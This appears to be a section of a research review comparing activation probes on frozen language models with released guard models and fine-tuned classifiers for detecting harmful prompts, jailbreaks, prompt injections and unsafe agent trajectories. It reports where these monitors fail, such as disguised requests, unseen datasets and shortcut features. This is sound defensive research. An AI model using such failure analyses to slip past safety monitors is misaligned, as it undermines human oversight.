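Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, went further from ordinary content safety and used far less training data. They trained a separate linear classifier for each domain on 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts. At every layer of a frozen model, they computed the direction along which the two classes' averages lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. They kept the layer where this direction best separated another 100 prompts, then trained a logistic regression or a support vector machine (another linear classifier) on that layer alone.

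Their main test was PolyGuard, a dataset of prompts that break or respect policies in areas such as finance, law and human resources. It is unrelated to the guard model of the same name. They also used a set of prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written texts with subtle hate speech. Some of the F1 scores, on a scale of 100, are:

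| Test | Head on Llama 3.2 3B | Head on BERT-base | Granite Guardian 5B | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 99.0 | 95.5 | 87.5 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Law | 97.9 | 90.9 | 80.1 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| Social media (messaging) | 79.4 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 62.1 | 4.8 |
| Prompt injection | 87.4 | 80.8 | 41.7 | 59.1 | 32.6 |
| ToxiGen | 74.4 | 68.8 | 19.2 | 54.0 | 23.8 |

An F1 of zero means ShieldGemma correctly flagged no violations. Its policies cover harms such as hate speech and harassment, but not requests that break a financial rule, so the score is very weak evidence of how well it detects the harms it was built for.

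The high scores in the first two columns also need some caution. BERT's layer 0 holds word vectors before the network has mixed in any context, and a classifier on that layer reached an AUROC of 0.97 on the education prompts and 0.98 on the human resources prompts, so vocabulary alone nearly separates the classes. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in similar datasets. On four of the seven public compliance benchmarks they audited, a classifier that only counts words and ignores the policy scored so high that the benchmark could not show whether a detector had used the rule.

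The ToxiGen comparison has a different weakness, which is that the best guard may have flagged nearly every text as toxic. That guard, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, had an F1 of 66.8, well above the 8-billion-parameter version. If half of the texts are toxic, flagging every text gives an F1 of 66.7. The best head scored less than eight points above the 1-billion-parameter guard.

### Tests that released guards win

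In other comparisons, the guard models match or outperform the classifier heads. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a linear head on each of 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each head was trained on only 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 benign instructions from Alpaca. The test added harmful prompts from two datasets that the heads had not trained on, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and safe prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

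The table gives the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, separately for each kind of benign prompt. The ranges cover the three harmful datasets. Latent Guard also classifies prompts from hidden states, by comparing a prompt's states with the average states of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Classifier | AUROC overall | Harm caught, against Alpaca | Harm caught, against XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
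| WildGuard 7B | 0.998 | 99.7–100% | 97.5–99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.994 | 94.4–98.5% | 86.9–92.5% |
| Linear head, mean of 12 models | 0.982 | 59.6–86.7% | 76.9–94.1% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 49.1–75.7% | 31.0–60.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.939 | 80.0–95.4% | 14.5–30.5% |

WildGuard is nearly perfect, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every pairing of harmful and benign data. Llama Guard 3 also beats the head overall, and its performance drops only slightly on the look-alikes. ShieldGemma is the only guard whose performance drops sharply on them. Its overall AUROC is 0.939, but at a 1% false-positive rate it misses about 70% of harmful prompts across the whole test.

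The test puts the classifier heads at a disadvantage in some ways. Their backbones are much smaller than the guard models, they were trained on only 200 prompts, and the pooling used for the table works less well than using the last token of the prompt in its chat format. On four instruction-tuned models, using the last token raised the mean AUROC to 0.993 and the share of harmful prompts caught to 90.8%, close to Llama Guard 3's 93.2% but well below WildGuard's 99.6%. The XSTest columns are noisy, since 1% of 250 benign prompts is only two or three false alarms.

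Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained heads on 15 backbones with up to 32 billion parameters, using 2,000 training prompts per class. On new prompts from the training sources, the heads and Llama Guard 3 were all nearly perfect. They then assembled 1,712 harmful and 536 benign prompts with misleading wording. These include harmful requests written in slang or given a respectable justification, and harmless instructions containing one or two violent-sounding words.

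On these, a linear probe at the end of the user's message had a median AUROC of 0.809, and Llama Guard 3, which was not tuned for the test, had 0.811. Each threshold was also set so that the classifier flagged as many benign prompts as the backbone refused, typically 4.5%. At those thresholds, Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5% of the harmful prompts, the linear probe 31.5%, and a small neural network on the same vectors 36.0%.

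One kind of head did beat the guard: Latent Guard caught 43.9% when it used the last token before the model's reply, even with only 200 training prompts. Mishra and colleagues show that the score at that position largely tracks whether the model is about to refuse. The score is therefore least useful on harmful requests that the model is willing to answer, which are the ones that most need a separate check.

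### What a head learns from the training split

A head trained on a benchmark's training split learns which kinds of text the test will contain and how the annotators labeled borderline cases. A released guard model follows its developers' policy, and where that policy differs from the annotators' labels, the model loses points for classifications that are correct under the policy.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, of which 300 are clearly harmful, 600 are clearly benign and 100 are borderline, such as questions about how much of a medicine is dangerous. A guard classifies every clear case correctly and lets all the borderline ones through. A head is worse on the clear cases: it misses 30 of the harmful prompts and flags 30 of the benign ones. But it has learned the benchmark's treatment of borderline prompts and gets 90 of those 100 right. Their F1 scores depend on how the benchmark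 labels the borderline prompts:

| Classifier | Borderline labelled harmful | Borderline labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Guard as released | 85.7 | 100 |
| Head trained on this benchmark | 91.1 | 88.5 |
| Head trained under the opposite policy | 78.9 | 78.3 |

In the first column, the guard has 300 true positives, no false positives and 100 misses, which gives an F1 of 600 / 700, or 85.7%. It makes no mistakes on the clear cases but still scores more than five points below the head. The bottom row shows that the head has the same weakness on a benchmark with a different policy.

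Several of the studies provide evidence that this happens in practice. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the hidden states of the guards themselves, leaving the guards' weights unchanged. The mean F1 rose from 77.0 to 87.1 for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 83.4 to 87.6 for Qwen3Guard-4B. So the guards' low scores don't come from a lack of information in their hidden states. Jiao and colleagues attribute gains like this to layers that an ordinary guard's output makes little use of. That may be part of the explanation, but the new head was also trained on the benchmarks' labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

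*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, reports a similar result. Llama Guard 3, with heads trained on its frozen hidden states, outperformed every other guard on the paper's benchmarks except SingGuard-NSFA.

Most of LionGuard 2's advantage comes from local training data. Tan and colleagues trained the same architecture on different data, and it averaged an F1 of 80.3 with Singaporean comments alone and 45.3 with public English datasets alone. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on local data also raised its Singlish score from 55.2 to 89.8.

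Detectors with fine-tuned embeddings can show the same benefit. After adaptation to each dataset, the one in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) beat the released Llama Guard 3 8B on all four of the paper's benchmarks.

The labelling policy could also explain why SIREN's precision and recall stay close to each other on every benchmark, while Qwen3Guard-0.6B has a recall of 95% on SafeRLHF and 63% on Aegis. A guard with one fixed policy would vary like this between benchmarks whose labels disagree, but a head trained on labels from all of them would not. If the head can tell from a text's style which dataset it came from, it can even apply a different policy to each. Jiao and colleagues instead suggest that general language models have a more consistent concept of harm than guards do.

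Part of a mismatch can come from the threshold alone. Sadhu and colleagues tested guards on descriptions of cases that might break rules on data protection, healthcare, finance and similar matters. At their released thresholds, the guards flagged few violations, with F1 scores between 9 and 27. They then reset each threshold using ten labelled pairs of compliant and violating cases. Qwen3Guard 8B's F1 rose from 15.8 to 80.4 and WildGuard's from 12.4 to 71.5, without any change to the models' weights.

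The team's own detector, a single direction in a 1-billion-parameter model's hidden states, still did better. Its F1 was 89.5, and its AUROC was 0.952, compared with 0.908 for the best guard. The higher AUROC means it ranked these cases better, but unlike the guards, it had been fitted on examples from the same domains.

Some guards accept a written policy as input, so an operator can try to correct a mismatch by editing the policy instead of training the model, but this may not work well. Sadhu and colleagues tested this with Latent Policy Guard, a model built to judge text against whatever rules it receives. When they replaced the rule a case had violated with one that permitted the same conduct, the verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases.

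### What a reader may infer

A win for the head in such a table suggests that an operator with labelled texts that resemble its own traffic and follow its own policy can expect a small head to do about as well as a guard used without further training, and often better. Such an operator would have the same training advantage in practice. Singapore's government, for example, needed a classifier for Singlish, and no released guard in the comparison came close to the head's accuracy.

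The same table can't show that the head detects harm better in general, or that fine-tuning a whole guard is wasted effort. An operator without labelled data is closer to the guards' position in these tables, and WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 is probably the safer choice for obvious, widely agreed harms.

How much a head's lead over a guard model means depends on details that are often in an appendix. A lead on a dataset that neither classifier trained on, like SIREN's on reasoning traces, counts for more than one on a benchmark whose training split the head has used. A lead in AUROC, or against a guard whose threshold has been reset, counts for more than a lead in F1 at the guard's default setting. To attribute a lead to the frozen design itself, researchers would need to train the head and a fine-tuned version of the same backbone on the same labels.

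## Comparing the two on the same data and backbone

When researchers train both kinds of classifier on the same labels, the head is no longer the only one trained to follow the benchmark's labelling policy, and its large leads over guard models shrink or disappear. In the most closely matched test, a single linear probe scores about four points below full fine-tuning of the same backbone, and a more elaborate head matches full fine-tuning.

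### What a fair comparison holds equal

To measure the effect of freezing the backbone, researchers have to change that and nothing else. In practice, a fair comparison meets these conditions:

- Both methods start from the same pretrained network, so that neither size nor pretraining can explain the result.
- Both train on the same examples with the same labels.
- Both face the same test items, none of which appear in the training data. This is easy to get wrong with public datasets. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, found that 219 of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis 2.0 also appear in its training split, 34 of them with a different label.
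- Both get the same tuning effort, with the same kind of search over settings such as the learning rate, on validation data.
- Researchers train each method with several random seeds.
- They decide before the experiment how small a difference counts as "equal".

The number of seeds limits how small a difference a study can detect. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and each method has n seeds, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

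difference ≈ 2.8 σ √(2/n)

If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points, which is realistic for a small fine-tuned model, a comparison with 15 seeds per method can detect a difference of about 2 points. With three seeds per method, the smallest detectable difference is about 4.6 points, and with one seed it is about 8. Most papers on guard models report a single run per method and discuss gaps of three or four points.

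A non-significant difference is not evidence of equality, because a study with few seeds will find few significant differences even when the methods differ. Alderete's team therefore called two methods equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within ±2 points.

### How much the output format and the tuning matter

Alderete and colleagues isolated the effect of a classifier's output format by varying it and training every model they compared, either with LoRA or in full. They used the Ettin pair, an encoder and a decoder with 400 million parameters each and the same pretraining data. In the encoder, every token's vector depends on the whole text, while the decoder processes text from left to right and can generate it.

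All versions trained on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe prompts flagged and the share of safe prompts passed, on 1,709 test prompts from the same dataset:

| Model and output | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a head | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Decoder with a head | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Decoder that writes a verdict | 78.7 | 81.3 |
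| Decoder that writes a verdict, then a reason | 82.7 | 82.6 |

Replacing the decoder's head with a written verdict raised the score by 0.67 points under LoRA and 0.57 under full fine-tuning. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the 95% intervals exclude a gain of more than about 2.1 points. So when a classifier head and a generative guard model differ by ten points, the written verdict is very unlikely to be the reason.

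The learning rate mattered more. At rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning beat LoRA on the encoder by 2.06 points. The 90% interval, from 1.17 to 2.95, crossed the margin, so the test was inconclusive. The team then tried six learning rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and both methods did best at a quarter of their original rate. In 15 new runs each at the chosen rates, LoRA scored 84.45 and full fine-tuning 84.07, and the interval for the difference lay well inside the margin. LoRA gained 1.9 points from a better learning rate and full fine-tuning lost 0.6, so about three-quarters of the change came from LoRA.

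Adding a one-sentence reason to the training target raised LoRA's score by 4.0 points. The decoder writes the reason after the verdict, so the reason can only improve the verdict through training. Ministral 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote the reasons after seeing each prompt's human label. The team tested replacing them with other text of similar length. A fixed sentence gave no gain, reasons written for other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain, and reasons from prompts with any label kept 42%. The gain therefore depends partly on what the reason says. The 4.0 points are probably an overestimate, because halving the learning rate improved the model without reasons by 1.7 points, and the model with reasons did not get the same adjustment. For full fine-tuning, adding reasons gained 1.3 points, with an interval that reaches zero.

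These results come from one dataset and one small model size, and the same models did much worse on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that look harmful. Still, they suggest that a poorly chosen learning rate or training on only a label can lower a fine-tuned model's score by two to four points, which is as large as many of the gaps between heads and guards.

### Freezing and fine-tuning the same backbone

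The most direct comparison concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a payment service. In *Agent Safety from Within* (2026), Jiao and Anderson, who also worked on SIREN, classify an agent's whole trajectory: the user's request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. A trajectory can be unsafe even if no single message looks harmful, for example when the agent makes a payment that the user only asked it to review.

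Their system, TACIT, comes in three versions, all on a frozen general-purpose model:

1. The probe is a logistic regression on one layer. It uses the last token's vector joined to the average of all token vectors, which gives 5,121 parameters on Qwen3-4B and 8,193 on Llama 3.1 8B.
2. The ensemble averages the outputs of several such probes, chosen on validation data.
3. The multi-layer version selects the most useful entries from many layers, much as SIREN does, and averages several classifiers trained on them.

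The data came from six benchmarks with 9,487 trajectories, of which 3,996 are unsafe. Jiao and Anderson kept a fifth for testing and put trajectories that share a scenario and user request on the same side of the split.

TACIT's probe on Qwen3-4B has a mean macro-F1 of 80.7, well above the released guards. The best of them, AgentDoG-4B, which is a guard for agents, scores 62.3, while Llama Guard 3 8B scores 52.2 and Qwen3Guard-4B scores 38.4. Part of the gap comes from the guards' thresholds. With a threshold chosen for each benchmark on that benchmark's training data, the three guards reach 65.5, 60.9 and 54.4. The rest of the gap is ambiguous in the same way as the comparisons in the previous section, because only TACIT was trained on these benchmarks.

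Jiao and Anderson therefore fine-tuned every weight of the same two backbones on the same pool of trajectories, with "safe" or "unsafe" as the target. They then also trained TACIT's classifiers on the hidden states of the fine-tuned models. The mean macro-F1 scores are:

| Source of the verdict | Qwen3-4B, frozen | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, frozen | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
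| The model's own written verdict | – | 84.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Probe | 80.7 | 84.3 | 81.6 | 85.4 |
| Ensemble | 85.4 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
| Multi-layer | 86.2 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The frozen probe trails the fine-tuned model by 3.5 points on Qwen and 4.2 on Llama. The frozen multi-layer version is 2.0 points ahead of the fine-tuned model on Qwen and 0.4 behind it on Llama. On the fine-tuned backbones, a probe does about as well as the written verdict, which fits Alderete and colleagues' finding that the output format matters little.

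Each row uses the same classifier and varies only the backbone's training. Fine-tuning adds 3.6 and 3.8 points for the single probe, but only 0.3 and 1.6 for the multi-layer version. A classifier that uses several layers therefore seems to get most of the benefit of fine-tuning without it. The multi-layer classifier on the fine-tuned model has the highest score on both backbones. It beats the fine-tuned model's own verdict by 2.3 and 1.2 points, with confidence intervals that exclude zero, so an operator who has already fine-tuned a guard can gain a little by training a head on it.

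The averages hide some large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen probe | Qwen multi-layer | Qwen fine-tuned | Llama probe | Llama multi-layer | Llama fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 97.0 | 94.9 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 96.5 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 86.5 | 89.6 | 79.7 | 89.6 | 95.0 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 94.5 | 92.8 | 89.5 | 95.0 | 94.1 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 89.8 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 88.5 | 89.8 |
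| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 72.7 | 65.7 | 67.5 | 69.8 | 61.4 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 76.9 | about 74 | 66.6 | 72.2 | about 78 |

Fine-tuning does best on TraceSafe, where the evidence of harm is often a detail such as a missing parameter description in a tool's definition. The frozen backbones do best on OpenAgentSafety, by 7.0 and 8.4 points. That benchmark has only 259 test trajectories, and the frozen scores are uncertain by more than five points either way. Without OpenAgentSafety, the multi-layer version would lead fine-tuning by about one point on Qwen and trail it by about two on Llama.

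The study meets the checklist's conditions on backbone, labels and test split, but not all of the others. For the frozen classifiers, Jiao and Anderson searched over layers, pooling rules and penalties, then searched for the best combination. For fine-tuning, they used a single learning rate on both backbones, taken from the official recipe for Qwen models. That may not matter much, since full fine-tuning was fairly insensitive to its learning rate in the 400-million-parameter study. The amount of training data may also differ, because they refitted the frozen classifiers on the whole training pool after fixing their settings, but held back a quarter of it in each fine-tuning run to choose a checkpoint. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test trajectories but not the variation between training runs. They describe the multi-layer version and fine-tuning as "on par", which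 is reasonable given gaps of +2.0 and −0.4, but they set no margin in advance.

Training the frozen probe took 0.36 hours, compared with 2.11 hours for full fine-tuning. The multi-layer probe took less than a third of the fine-tuning time. The frozen backbone processed each trajectory only once, while fine-tuning ran the whole backbone forwards and backwards on every trajectory three times.

The frozen classifiers score much lower on benchmarks they were not trained on. When Jiao and Anderson left one benchmark at a time out of training and tested on it, the multi-layer version averaged 65.7 on Qwen and 63.5 on Llama, about 20 points lower than before. The single probe averaged 62.6 and 58.3, while AgentDoG scored 61.1 on the same trajectories. On ATBench, the multi-layer version on Qwen fell from 94.5 to 58.7. AgentDoG has an advantage on ATBench because its developers built the benchmark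 with the same process as their training data. On the three benchmarks they did not use for evaluation, the multi-layer version leads AgentDoG by 9.2 points. The fine-tuned backbones were not tested this way, so the results don't show whether freezing or fine-tuning generalises better to a new source of trajectories.

### A large frozen backbone against a small trained one

Operators often face a different choice. They already run a large chatbot, and can either put a classifier head on its hidden states or train a much smaller model as a separate classifier. Both classifiers can be trained on the same labels, but their backbones differ by design.

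*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at Anthropic. The training data was about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and many of these were disguised with ciphers, other languages or jailbreak templates. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 synthetic ones, some disguised in ways absent from the training data, and 2,500 that human attackers had written against another system.

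The team compared heads on a large Claude 3 model with four smaller models from the same family, which it fine-tuned on the same data. Running the smaller models costs about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much as running the large one. The metric, log-space AUROC, is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, for false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The false-positive rate is on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

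Two of the probes, one with an exponential moving average and one with a suffix question, ranked between the 2% and the 9% classifier. A probe on the average of all tokens did worse than even the smallest trained model, so testing only that pooling rule would have led to the opposite conclusion about probes.

With only its last layer retrained, the large model matched the 25% classifier and scored slightly below the fully trained large model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. On this backbone, retraining a single layer therefore gave most of the benefit of full training, while a linear probe gave much less.

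McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with open models in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The task was to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, which is broader than detecting misuse because it includes ordinary requests for medical or investment advice. They trained probes on one layer of a frozen Llama 3.3 70B, and used the same synthetic conversations to fine-tune every weight of models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models classified conversations with a linear head instead of generating a written verdict. On six test sets from other sources, with three seeds per method, the probes had a higher mean AUROC than the 1-billion-parameter models and Gemma 3 12B, but a lower one than Llama 3.1 8B.

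The probes looked weaker at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model in the study. Neither catches enough to be used alone if each flag blocks a user.

The fine-tuned model did better than the probes in the third study. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained four probes on a frozen Qwen2.5-32B and used LoRA to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Both approaches used the same 20,000 question–answer pairs for training, half of them unsafe. The researchers tested both on 829 answers that the 32-billion-parameter model had given to jailbreak prompts. They also tested the streaming version of Qwen3Guard as released.

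| Classifier | AUROC | Harm caught at the strict threshold | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean of all tokens | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% |
| Probe, maximum of rolling means | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuned 7B model | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% |

The differences in AUROC look small, but the differences in false-positive rate are large. The rolling probe and the fine-tuned model catch the same share of harmful answers, but the probe flags more than 30 times as many harmless ones. The team set the strict threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate, but used only 51 safe answers to do so. One false alarm in that set is already 2%, so the exact rates depend on chance. The trained models also score higher on AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

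The ranking changed when the classifiers had to judge answers while the model was still writing them. The rolling probe caught 91.3% of the harmful answers and raised false alarms on 1.7% of the safe ones. The fine-tuned 7B model caught 57.5%, with false alarms on 16.3%. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8%, with false alarms on 5.8%, and usually raised the alarm earlier. A classifier that does well on finished answers can evidently do badly on partial ones, even when another trained on the same data does well.

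Guan and colleagues also passed answers from two other models through the 32-billion-parameter backbone and scored them with the same probes. The mean probe, which had done best on the backbone's own answers, fell to an AUROC of 0.844 on one model's answers and 0.784 on the other's. The rolling probe scored higher, at 0.962 and 0.887, and the fine-tuned model scored higher still, at 0.968 and 0.955. Anyone who wants to use a frozen backbone to check another model's text should test it on that model's text.

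The three studies seem to disagree about whether the large frozen model or the small trained one wins, but the trained models differ greatly in relative size:

| Study | Trained model's size or cost, relative to the frozen backbone | Which scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | 1.4% | Probe |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2% | Probe |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 9% | Trained model |
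| McKenzie and colleagues | 11% | Trained model |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 17% | Probe |
| Guan and colleagues | 22% | Trained model (on finished answers) |

The probe outperforms the trained model when the backbone is about fifty times larger than the trained model, and does worse when the backbone is at most about ten times larger. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model is the one exception. The tasks and model families differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a probe on a very large chatbot is a strong alternative to a tiny classifier and probably a weak alternative to a classifier a quarter of the chatbot's size.

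### Why size can make up for training

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the backbone's features. If a small model's features don't distinguish a question about storing a chemical safely from a disguised request to make it dangerous, a probe trained on them can't either. A larger model has learned more such distinctions in pretraining, and a probe can use them.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how much backbone size helps. They built six datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a request for a printer that can produce passable banknotes and the same request about stage money. This makes it hard to score well from vocabulary alone. They then trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labels.

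They define a probe's error E as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labels, the error on a task of telling true statements from false ones fell from 0.18 on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion. For a model with N billion parameters, it follows the curve:

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Each doubling of the model's size therefore cuts the error by about 14%. With D labels instead of a very large number, the error is:

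E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

The second term is the part of the distance from guessing to the model's best possible score that the probe has yet to cover. Because D is multiplied by √N, a larger model also needs fewer labels to get close to its best. Converted back to AUROC, the formula gives:

| Training labels | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
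|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

On this task, 1,000 labels with the large model work about as well as a million with the small one. The formula is typically off by about 0.03, and by over 0.1 at worst, so these figures are approximate. The same kind of curve fitted all six tasks and five model families, but its slope varied a good deal. Doubling the model size cut the error by 24% for Qwen3.5 but only 7% for Ministral 3, so size alone is a poor basis for choosing a backbone.

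Wu and Wei froze every backbone, so their curves explain why probes improve with size but not why a probe would beat a small model trained for the task. Anthropic's 2025 study offers some evidence on that. On held-out prompts like the training data, the large model with a few retrained layers had a much higher loss than small, fully trained models that matched it on the real test. The small models had learned the synthetic data better, but this advantage didn't carry over to unfamiliar disguises and human attacks. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better generalisation. A small model that trains all its weights on 70,000 synthetic prompts can learn quirks of the program that generated them, while a large model with most of its weights fixed has less opportunity to and starts with broader knowledge of language, ciphers and biology.

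The small models in that study could perhaps have been better. Each was pretrained on an amount of data proportional to its size, but a company that planned to run a small classifier on all its traffic could justify pretraining it for much longer, or training it to imitate a larger classifier. Cunningham's team expects that either step could make the small model the better choice again.

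## Testing on data the classifier was not trained on

Most scores in the preceding sections come from test texts that share their sources with the training texts. Scores on new sources are usually much lower. TACIT's macro-F1, for example, was about 20 points lower on benchmarks left out of its training. A service's own traffic is also a new source, so scores on new sources are a better estimate of how a classifier will perform there.

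### How a head can learn the source of a text

As with Legilimens, a head can score well just by recognising where a text came from if each source contains only one class, as many public datasets do. For example, AdvBench contains only harmful requests and the Enron corpus only ordinary office emails, so a head trained on both may miss a harmful email.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and indirect injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, document or tool result for an AI agent to find. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious texts and five contain only benign ones, and these 11 datasets supply 61% of the texts.

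Based on the published counts, a classifier that scored each text only by the share of malicious texts in its source dataset would classify about 90% of the texts correctly and reach an AUROC of about 0.97, without using the content of the text. A head can come close to this because hidden states differ a lot between datasets. Fomin trained a logistic regression on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to identify the source dataset, and it was correct 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

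### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

An ordinary test split can't expose this problem, because it contains the same datasets as the training split. Leave-one-dataset-out testing can:

1. Collect K datasets and merge any that share a method of construction. Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets that used the same system prompt.
2. Set one dataset aside completely and train the head on the other K − 1.
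3. Classify every text in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn, which takes K trained heads.
5. Report the result for each dataset as well as the overall score.

Each round takes minutes with logistic regression on stored vectors. A guard model would need a new fine-tuning run for every dataset, so this test takes far less compute with classifier heads.

Fomin ran it on four backbones, with a logistic regression on the last token of the user's message. The comparison is with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled texts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn:

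| Backbone | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, unseen datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

All four backbones score nearly perfectly in cross-validation, the usual test, even though the two Qwen models do much worse on unseen datasets. A larger head didn't help on Llama 3.1 8B, where a two-layer neural network reached only 0.841 on unseen datasets.

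The gap also appears outside the datasets that are wholly harmful or wholly benign. On five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the head had not trained on the dataset. Results also varied widely between datasets. The Llama head caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both contain harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, it caught 98.9%, while the head on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

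The overall AUROC should be interpreted with care because it pools scores from 17 different heads. If one head generally gives lower scores than another, the pooled figure can fall even when each head ranks its own test texts correctly. Scores do seem to shift this way here, since the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Shifted scores and poor ranking would both hurt an operator who uses a single threshold, but a new threshold can fix only the shifted scores. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by ranking each dataset's malicious texts against one shared pool of benign texts. This also provides an AUROC for datasets that contain only malicious texts.

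In *Latent Undertow*, a follow-up with more data and more kinds of head, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found a similar drop. They trained five head designs on 168,440 texts from 29 datasets, again using Llama 3.1 8B. The linear head had an AUROC of 0.998 in cross-validation, but on unseen datasets the five designs scored between 0.81 and 0.92. Most of the variation between rounds came from which dataset they left out.

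### Shortcuts and attempted remedies

To find out what the heads had learned, Fomin used sparse autoencoders. These networks convert a hidden state into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token, that are easier to interpret than the original entries. Fomin trained a logistic regression on the features, retrained it with each dataset left out, and calculated how much of its weight each feature kept in the worst case:

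rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on all datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. If rⱼ is below 0.5, the feature counts as a shortcut, because most of its weight depended on a single dataset.

By this definition, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights are shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B, and 44% on Gemma 3 27B. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Some shortcuts only identify a dataset, for example by its email formatting. Others separate malicious from benign texts well across the whole collection, but one of these kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin removed a single prompt-injection dataset.

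On Llama, removing the 14 shortcut features changed the mean AUROC on unseen mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these particular features cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies also failed, changing average accuracy on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. They included reweighting the datasets, balancing the classes, and adversarial training, which discourages the classifier from using information that identifies the dataset. Another remedy removed the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identify the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34 on InjecAgent, and the average across all unseen datasets fell by 1.75. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Removing the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems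 to remove some of the information that identifies an attack.

Changing the input to the head has helped a little more. David and Fomin added an instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign, which is a form of the suffix question. Across nine malicious datasets, each left out of training in turn, average AUROC rose by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model that was already near its ceiling. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked nearly as well, while adding an unrelated fact about the ocean made no difference on Llama, so the request to classify seems to matter more than the stated criterion.

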